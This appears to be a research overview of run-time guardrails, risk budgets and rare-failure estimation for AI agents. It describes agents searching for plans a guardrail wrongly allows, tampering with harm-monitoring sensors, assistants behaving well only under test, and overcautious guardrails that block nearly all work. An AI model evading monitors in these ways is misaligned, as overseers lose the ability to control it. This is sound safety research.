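The same happens with any set of hypotheses. Let p(o) be the true probability of an outcome o, and m(o) the weighted average of the probabilities the hypotheses give it. If the true hypothesis has weight w before the outcome, then by Bayes' rule the inverse of its weight after o is m(o) / (w·p(o)). To get the expected value of this inverse, we multiply by p(o) and add up over the outcomes that can occur. The p(o) cancel, which leaves the sum of the m(o) divided by w. Since the m(o) add up to at most 1, the expected value is at most 1/w, which was the inverse before the outcome. A quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale.

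Under Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the probability that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, provided it can't be negative. The paper's example is a share price. If the price never rises on average, nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. But if the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, an investor could buy now, sell if that happened, and make a profit on average. The inverse weight rises a hundredfold exactly when the weight falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

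In general, no better limit is possible. Suppose a rival hypothesis has nearly all the prior weight and assigns probability 1 to some first observation, while the true hypothesis assigns it probability 0.01, and the two agree about everything after that. There is then a 1 per cent chance that the true hypothesis's weight falls to about a hundredth of its prior value and stays there forever.

### Which hypotheses can block an action

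The guardrail ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the sum of its own weight and the weights of all the hypotheses ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps.

The running total never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every hypothesis with a weight of α or more. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true hypothesis and so never underestimates the probability of harm from any action.

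| Rule | Hypotheses that set the estimate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All four | 1.9% |
| Largest product | C | 30% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.1 | A and B | 1% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.01 | A, B and C | 30% |
| Highest estimate, α = 0.0005 | All four | 100% |

With α = 0.1, the estimate that is meant to be cautious is lower than the average. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a harmless hypothesis has weight 0.5, and a million hypotheses under which the action is deadly share the other half equally. With α = 0.001, the guardrail keeps only the harmless hypothesis and estimates no risk, while the average is 50 per cent. The theorem still holds, because it would require a far smaller α if one of the million were true. But designers who can't be sure that their α is small enough could block an action whenever either estimate is above the threshold.

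A simpler bound does not need the ranking. It is the largest product of a hypothesis's weight and the probability of harm under that hypothesis, divided by δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In the example, δ is 0.01 and the prior weight is 0.05, so the bound is 0.0147 / 0.0005, or about 29. This is no use to the designers, because no probability can exceed 1.

### The price of the guarantee

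The designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they can only guess how small its prior weight might be. If they allow for a weight as low as one in a million and want δ = 0.01, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. Any hypothesis with a weight of at least one in 100 million can then block an action.

Under a prior that favours short descriptions, twins like those in Cohen and Hutter's proof easily reach that weight. If one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, a twin that differs only in making the proposed action deadly can block the action if the exception takes no more than 26 bits to describe. No evidence counts against such a twin until someone takes the action, so the guardrail may block nearly every new action.

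The trap bandit shows both the benefit and the drawback of a cautious guardrail. Suppose a guardrail starts with a 1 per cent probability that the world is risky, although 99 per cent of worlds are. It uses α = 0.001 and blocks any pull with an estimated chance of disaster above 0.1 per cent. Once it is clear which arm pays better, the chance of disaster from pulling that arm is 1 per cent under the risky hypothesis. A guardrail that averages over the hypotheses estimates the chance as 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, and lets the agent keep pulling the arm. The cautious guardrail uses the 1 per cent estimate from the risky hypothesis and blocks the arm.

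At the start, however, either arm could be the trap. Each is dangerous under a hypothesis of weight 0.005, so the cautious guardrail blocks both, and the agent cannot find out which is which by pulling them. It can begin only if it gets data from elsewhere, such as records of someone else's pulls.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists how to limit such overcaution as its first open problem. One suggestion is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Collecting evidence first, as in Cohen and Hutter's design, would also help. Once the weight of the true hypothesis has risen to 0.5, any α below 0.005 gives the same 99 per cent guarantee. But the designers would have to be right about that weight without being able to identify the true hypothesis.

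### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules in a bandit problem where too much reward is fatal. Each of the ten arms has ten yes-or-no features, set at random and visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from the rewards it gets. It tends to choose the arms it expects to give the most reward.

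The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a set level, roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. An arm whose average reward equals that level causes an explosion on half its pulls. The setup imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails, at several values of the rejection threshold c. One guardrail is given the true hypothesis, which the others don't have.

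| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True hypothesis (cheating) | Almost no deaths when c is small enough, many when c = 0.1 |
| Average | No deaths when c is small. Frequent deaths when it is larger, and generally less reward than with the cheating guardrail |
| Largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Highest estimate, α near 0 | Rejects almost everything, so few deaths and little reward, even when c is larger |
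| Highest estimate, middling α | Much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest estimate, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so frequent deaths |

Raising α increased the reward up to a point. With c = 0.1, the reward began to fall at high values of α because the agent often died too early to collect it.

The theorem covers only settings that make the agent nearly useless. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00001. With α = 0.1, the guardrail starts by considering only ten of the 1,024 hypotheses, because all the weights are equal and the eleventh is less than a tenth of the running total.

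A separate test measured the estimates while an agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. The estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the less dangerous arms. But when an action's true probability of harm was one half, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the cautious rule to a simple average. But it was an easy test for averaging, because the hidden list was drawn from the agent's own prior. The cautious rule should do better than averaging when the prior is badly wrong, as in the trap bandit, and this experiment did not test that case.

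### Many small risks

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at c = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. If every action has a 0.1 probability of harm, the paper calculates, the probability of death over 25 steps is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

The guarantee has the same weakness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates are never too low, so each action that passes has a true probability of harm of at most c. Over n actions, the lifetime risk is therefore at most

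n × c + δ

The term δ counts only once, because the guarantee covers all times together, but the other term grows by c with every action. With c = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 per cent after 100 actions. After 1,000 it is above 100 per cent, so it no longer constrains the risk, which could be about 63 per cent. To keep the lifetime risk within 1 per cent over a million actions, with half of that set aside for δ, c would have to be 5 × 10⁻⁹. Few ordinary actions would pass such a strict test under every hypothesis in a broad set.

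If riskier actions yield more reward, as in the exploding bandit, an agent that seeks reward will tend to propose actions that fall just within the limit.

The risk does not build up in this way if every hypothesis predicts for certain whether an action does harm. The true probability of harm is then either 0 or 1, so with any threshold below 1, an action that passes under the true hypothesis is harmless. The total risk is therefore at most δ, however long the agent runs. The n × c term comes from randomness that remains even when the true hypothesis is known, such as a valve that sticks once in 1,000 uses.

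Designers could also limit the lifetime risk directly with a risk budget, an option mentioned in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the guardrail subtracts its estimate for each action from a fixed budget b, and blocks any action whose estimate is larger than what remains. The lifetime risk is then at most b + δ for any number of actions, and the agent can take a larger risk where it matters most. But cautious estimates use up the budget quickly. If they are ten times too high, the agent has to stop after taking only a tenth of the risk the designers were willing to accept. The section "What lifetime risk would be acceptable, and could it be shown?" discusses how large b should be.

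### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The bounds so far assume that the guardrail can compute its posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network to approximate it, as part of a design called Scientist AI. They worry that a network trained in the usual way might acquire goals of its own. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, explains that systems that learn to imitate people and optimise for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed. A guardrail with goals might let harmful actions through because they served those goals.

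The design tries to prevent this through its training data and its training signal. Most of the data record only that someone made a claim. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat". A different format marks direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the network has to include the claim's truth among the possible reasons. Users can then ask, in the format for facts, whether an action would cause harm, and get a probability that it would instead of a guess at what a person would write.

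Training brings the network's answers closer to the posterior for a fixed set of data. It never rewards the network for what happens after someone uses an answer. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor disinterested.

Training still involves chance, so it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm over the whole deployment by more than a chosen amount, compared with giving no answers. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm.

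Their safety bound sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every band where the trained predictor could end up, so the overall probability is also at most C × R. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

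Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in total. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

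The assumption matters a great deal, though. If 1 per cent of the predictors wrongly treat dependence on a chatbot as harmless, that one belief could produce all 10,000 errors, and R could be close to 1 per cent. A catastrophe that needs only one wrong answer, such as permission to open a valve, needs no coordination. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones, so it offers little protection against a single fatal action like the gamble.

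They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so only an accidental correlation could favour dangerous predictors. Nobody can compute C or R directly, but researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### Honest mistakes

The safety bound covers hidden goals, but Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. In a case of neglected danger, an honest predictor would give a low average risk, and the action could still be fatal. The 2024 harm bounds address this kind of mistake if the true hypothesis is in the set. A full argument for safety would need some version of both results.

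Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the exact posterior would make a good enough guardrail over the whole deployment. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger risk. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.01, and the increases add up. A thousand answers then multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2 per cent.

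The comparison with giving no answer also assumes that silence is safe. That is reasonable for a system that answers scientific questions, but a guardrail that blocked everything a self-driving car could do on a motorway might itself cause a crash. Bengio and colleagues say an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system can't learn what causes what from data unless it can also act or makes assumptions about causation. For example, hospital records might show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may give it only to the sickest. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects. Bengio and colleagues do include that assumption, but it doesn't settle this case, because both the illness and the drug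 come before the death. A cautious guardrail would keep both hypotheses and block the drug, which is safe only if the patients can do without it.

### Agents that find the guardrail's errors

In a forum note on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the harm bounds, agrees that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. Doing so may require a way to extract a model's knowledge even when nobody can check its answers, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. MacDermott describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

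Bengio thinks more computing power could make this kind of system safer, because it can bring approximations closer to the true posterior. But the cautious rule depends on the worst hypothesis in the set, so an approximation that is good on average is not enough. A guardrail that looked for that hypothesis by drawing random samples from the posterior would need about 460 million draws for a 99 per cent chance of finding it if its weight were 10⁻⁸. The paper suggests training a network to propose cautious hypotheses directly. Complete hypotheses about the real world may also be too large to search, so it would help to have bounds that work with partial explanations, such as the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

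The agent can make the guardrail's remaining errors more dangerous by searching for actions the guardrail allows. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful plan in 100,000. A test on 10,000 harmful plans chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. But an agent that tried a million harmful plans with high rewards would find about ten that the guardrail allows. This could happen without any intention to deceive, if the agent keeps trying new plans whenever the guardrail blocks one.

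In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares this to jailbreaks, the prompts that people use to get around an AI model's safety training, and says that it could happen if the agent is much smarter than its guardrail. The proposed remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject any action it can't assess reliably. This would stop plans that exploit ignorance the predictor can recognise, but a long enough search may also find a plan that the predictor is confident and wrong about, which the guardrail would not stop.

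### Tampering with the record of harm

An agent could also get past the guardrail by corrupting the data the guardrail learns from. Suppose the guardrail has two equally weighted hypotheses. In one, "harm" means that harm has occurred, and in the other, it means that the monitoring system has recorded harm. While the monitoring works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their weights stay equal.

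Now suppose the agent disables a sensor and then does something harmful, and the record shows no harm, just as the second hypothesis predicted. If the first hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of only 1 per cent, the ratio of their weights falls from 1:1 to 1:100. A second such incident brings it to 1:10,000. With α = 0.001, the first hypothesis can still block actions after one incident but not after two. The guardrail then no longer accounts for unrecorded harm, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

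*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* offers a partial defence. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both hypotheses until the monitoring first fails. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. To do so, it has to identify the attempt from its predicted effects, without any earlier examples of tampering.

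## What lifetime risk would be acceptable, and could it be shown?

Mentors, pessimism and guardrails can all reduce the risk of catastrophe, but every guarantee described so far leaves some risk or rests on an assumption that may be false. The fourth premise for trust is that people can accept the lifetime risk that remains. Testing this premise requires choosing a limit and showing that the agent's risk stays below it.

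### Risk budgets

A risk budget is the total probability of catastrophe people will accept over a whole period of operation. Suppose the budget is 1 per cent over a million epochs. If the risk is spread evenly, the compounding formula gives about 10⁻⁸ per epoch, or one in 100 million. How strict that is depends on the length of an epoch. A million epochs of one second take less than 12 days, while a million epochs of one hour take 114 years.

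In the running example, a posterior sampler meets this limit only if it gives the false hypothesis a weight of at most 10⁻⁸. If the weight starts at 0.001, the agent needs 17 harmless observations, each halving the weight, before its first epoch of operation. An expected-value agent gambles only when its ordinary reward falls below ε, so any equipment fault that could cause such a fall would have to occur less than once in 100 million epochs.

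Designers can also divide the budget unevenly. They might allow 0.5 per cent (5 × 10⁻⁶ per epoch) for the first 1,000 epochs, when the agent knows least. The remaining 999,000 epochs would get about 5 × 10⁻⁹ each. If a hundred unrelated faults could each cause the catastrophe, the designers would have to divide each of these figures among the hundred faults.

All copies of the agent share one budget. A single copy that completes one epoch per hour would take 114 years to use up a budget of a million epochs. A thousand copies would use it up in six weeks, and a million copies in one hour.

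Copies share the same prior, code and training, so they may fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in some epoch. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 per cent. If they all fail under the same conditions, that chance is 0.001 per cent, but then all 1,000 fail at once. Shared faults therefore lower the risk of a catastrophe that a single copy can cause, and greatly raise the risk of one that takes many copies. If a catastrophe requires ten copies to fail together, its probability is less than 1 in 10²⁶ with independent failures and 1 in 100,000 with shared ones.

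### Limits in other industries

Other dangerous industries have had numerical limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable". European certification guidance explains the figure by taking a target of one catastrophic accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours and dividing it among an assumed hundred possible failures.

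Two online lists, *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* and *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, collect limits from many fields. The table converts some of them into the risk they allow over a longer period.

| Event | Limit or goal | Risk over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 0.006% over 60,000 hours |
| Damage to a reactor's core, US and Japan | 10⁻⁴ per year | 0.4% over 40 years |
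| Damage to a reactor's core, France and Canada | 10⁻⁵ per year | 0.04% over 40 years |
| Large radioactive release, US and Japan | 10⁻⁵ per year | 0.04% over 40 years |
| Large radioactive release, France and Russia | 10⁻⁷ per year | 0.0004% over 40 years |
| Failure of a US bridge | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 0.02% over 75 years |

By these standards, a lifetime risk of 1 per cent is high even for a single bridge. But the limits apply to one bridge or one reactor at a time. If 400 reactors each ran for 40 years with a 10⁻⁴ annual chance of core damage, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 80 per cent. Society can survive a damaged reactor and learn from it, so it can tolerate a combined risk that would be unacceptable if one accident ended everything.

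The figures are also mostly targets for engineers' calculations. Engineers have good data on how often pumps and valves fail, but no comparable data for software. Aviation standards therefore specify how carefully developers must write and check the code, rather than requiring a probability of software failure.

### Limits for advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI mostly set a different kind of limit, a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists nine developers with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", a phrase that does not specify how small the risks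 must be. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of some harms, including those from loss of control.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on the risk itself. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from raising the probability that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They give no values for X and Y in this example. They consider such limits more principled than thresholds based on capabilities, but harder to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a research workshop, describes the thresholds in use as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It argues that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon is too vague to enforce consistently.

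In the running example, the agent's capabilities are a poor guide to the risk it poses. It is able to take the gamble in every epoch. The risk depends on the weight it gives the false hypothesis and on its decision rule, so two agents with identical abilities can have very different lifetime risks.

Some people in the field estimate risks far above any industrial limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares such estimates with a limit of one in 10 million per year for European nuclear plants. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell says the difference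 is a factor of 10 to 50 million.

That factor is too large, because it compares a total probability with an annual one, and a whole industry with one plant. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, estimates the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent over a decade, or about 1 per cent a year. This is 100,000 times the limit for one plant and 250 times the combined limit for 400 plants. Even a factor of 250 is enormous, given that no nuclear accident could kill everyone. But these estimates are personal judgements, and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted in the same report, calls them "absolutely unscientific".

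### Choosing the limit

One approach is to fix a maximum risk in advance and allow no exceptions. Russell argues for this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, comparing it to the safety requirements that aeroplanes and medicines must meet before anyone can sell them. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that the limit should be much stricter for a risk to everyone's life than for the risk of a skyscraper collapsing. A fixed limit is hard to relax under commercial pressure, but it ignores what an agent could achieve and gives developers no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it. British nuclear regulation partly solves the problem of incentives by using two figures. Ziosi and colleagues report that a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below 10⁻⁶ is "broadly acceptable". Many safety standards also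 require operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Others would weigh the expected harm against the benefits. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent saves more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, saving 10 million lives by curing diseases would justify an extinction risk of up to about 0.12 per cent. If future generations count too, and would include a hundred times as many people as are alive now, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.001 per cent.

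Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. It also uses the same decision rule as an expected-value agent, so large enough benefits can justify almost any risk. Designers who build a pessimistic agent because they distrust that rule should hesitate to use it to decide how pessimistic the agent must be.

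A third option is to compare the agent with what would happen without it. Prothom Alo reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, arguing that a pause by one company would leave less cautious rivals in the lead. This argument depends on the safer agent replacing the riskier one. Suppose the riskier agent carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and the safer one 3 per cent. If people use the safer agent instead of the riskier one, the risk falls to 3 per cent. If they use both, and the risks are independent, it rises to almost 8 per cent.

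Comparisons of this kind also let risk accumulate. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones, but Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers use many different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to add half a percentage point of risk to the last, twenty generations could add ten points. A cap on total risk would prevent this.

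Consent also matters, and some existing limits reflect it. For US rocket launches, *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ per launch for the most exposed worker but 10⁻⁶ for the most exposed member of the public, who did not choose to take part. The owner of an agent that could wreck a factory can ask the workers and neighbours for consent, but nobody can get everyone's consent to an agent that could end humanity, and future generations can't give theirs. Public decisions are the nearest substitute. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

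These approaches can work together if the most important one, a cap on risk, comes first. A public body could set the cap based on how many people are exposed and how far they have agreed to the risk, and developers could weigh costs and alternatives below it. A budget of 1 per cent might be reasonable for a factory whose workers understood the danger, but it would be far too high for human extinction.

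### Why testing cannot show a very low risk

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A larger p would make the clean record surprising, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of failure.

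To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁸, the agent would need 300 million trials without a failure, which is 300 times the million epochs it is meant to run. A test of a 1 per cent budget has to be about 300 times as long as the operation, whatever the operation's length.

A test in the real world would also be far more dangerous than the deployment. An agent with a risk of exactly 10⁻⁸ per epoch would meet the limit but have a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the test. The trials therefore have to be run in a simulation or another harmless setting, and the result is only as reliable as the match between that setting and the real world.

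Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the classic case against such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). At aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the 3/n rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the falling rate of errors as programmers fix them still required too much testing. Another option was to run several separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together, but nobody can confirm by experiment that such rare failures are independent.

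Designers who stack safeguards on an AI agent face this second problem. Suppose two guardrails each miss one harmful action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, one harmful action in a million gets past both. But if the second guardrail misses a tenth of the harmful actions that get past the first, one in 10,000 gets past both, a hundred times as many.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor who starts with almost no information and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for the same time again. More generally, after n safe epochs, the chance of surviving m more is about

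n / (n + m)

After 10,000 safe epochs, this assessor would give the agent about a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next million. A risk budget of 1 per cent would allow only about another hundred epochs.

Later Bayesian work, such as Strigini and Povyakalo's, gets better results by starting with more information (see "What a safe record is worth"). An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the agent has no dangerous fault can accept it under a 1 per cent budget without measuring a rate of 10⁻⁸. But testing alone can't justify that confidence, which needs other evidence, such as a proof or a close analysis of the design.

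Suppose the evidence is a theorem, like those for pessimistic agents and run-time harm bounds, which limits the risk to b if its assumptions hold. The assessor gives the assumptions a probability a, and expects a risk of f if they fail. The total risk is then at most

a × b + (1 − a) × f

With a = 0.99, b = 10⁻⁶ and f = 0.5, this is about 0.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the chance that the assumptions are false. A theorem that lowered b to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total. So an assessor could perhaps show that an agent meets a budget of 1 per cent. To show a lifetime risk of 10⁻⁷, the assessor would have to put the chance that the assumptions fail below one in 5 million. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in a claim such as "the true world is among the agent's hypotheses".

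### What driverless cars can count

It is much easier to show that a risk is acceptably low when failures are common and mostly minor, as they are with cars. In a 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Human drivers have enough injury crashes over that distance to make the difference clear.

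Deaths are already much harder to assess. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the average for human drivers. Analysts can partly make up for the lack of data by assuming that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths, which is plausible because many of the same mistakes cause both.

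If a catastrophe can happen only once, we can't estimate its risk by counting how often it happens. Counting minor errors may not help either, because they may have different causes. In the running example, we would learn nothing about the gamble from such a count. It may help with other dangers, but someone has to show that the minor errors and the catastrophe are linked.

### Average performance and catastrophic failure

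Ordinary training optimises average performance, which rare disasters barely affect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that causes a catastrophe in one episode in a million lowers its average reward by at most a millionth. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019) therefore measures the probability that an agent ever causes a catastrophe separately from the reward it earns if it doesn't. The paper defines a catastrophe as something that must not happen even once.

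Christiano assumes that, during training, the designers can ask an oracle whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, including records they have made up. With unlimited queries, they could then train the agent as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If it ever produces a catastrophic record, add that record to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again.
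3. Stop when no environment leads to a catastrophe.

There are too many environments for the first step to be practical. Christiano suggests replacing it with an adversary, a second AI system that learns to invent situations in which the agent fails. The agent begins each real episode only after the adversary has tried several times to find such a situation and failed. Christiano doubts that this would be enough by itself, because the adversary may miss some of these situations.

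The scheme also requires a policy that never causes a catastrophe, whatever the world is like. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this is a strong assumption, because some worlds produce disasters regardless of the agent's actions. For the assumption to hold, the oracle would have to count only disasters that the agent could have foreseen. But an agent with a false hypothesis can cause a disaster that it did not foresee, so such an oracle might not count the kind of failure in the running example.

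### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of rare failures in language models without waiting for them to happen. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request a hundred times and comply on the next attempt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how a model will behave over many more requests than anyone has tested. For each test request, they work out the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities, convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a request is. The points lie roughly on a straight line, and the researchers extend it to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer in a much larger set of requests.

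They used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst request for such information, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting for 300 million requests from a test of 1,000 would mean extending the line 300 times beyond that. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Even if they do, ten points can easily mislead if the test set is unusual.

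*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of harm for each request with fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. It then samples from the unsafe version and corrects for the difference in probability between the two versions, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives it about 100 times. Each one counts for only 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. In 500 samples from the original, the answer would probably not appear at all.

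The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its top answer, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. An estimate for one wording of a request can be wrong by a factor of about 200,000 for another. For one request about spreading xenophobia, another model's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent after an innocent rephrasing.

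A third method approaches the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts and keep those that produce the most severe behaviour. They then generate variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, keep the most severe of those, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each stage, eight stages reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced excessively long answers. However, they warn that their probabilities apply to artificial prompts and don't show how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

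Working in stages requires severity to come in degrees. This would suit the pressure tank with the warning light, because high pressure is a step towards a burst. The gamble has no intermediate steps, because the agent either takes it or doesn't. All three methods also need someone or something to recognise a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues use another language model as the judge, and note that it might miss harm produced by a capable misaligned system.

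### Reading the risk from the network itself

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano leads, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding a situation that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that might, very rarely, propose something disastrous. A catastrophe detector checks each proposal during training, but checking every proposal after deployment would cost too much. Searching for inputs that lead to disastrous proposals may fail because there are too many possible inputs to try, or because the assistant behaves well whenever its input looks like a test.

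The assistant might also misbehave with some small, constant probability. If that probability is one in a million per input, the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100,000 training inputs without misbehaving, but is almost certain to misbehave within ten million inputs after deployment. The same arithmetic applies to a posterior sampler whose false hypothesis keeps a constant weight.

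The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the probability from the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the three estimates.

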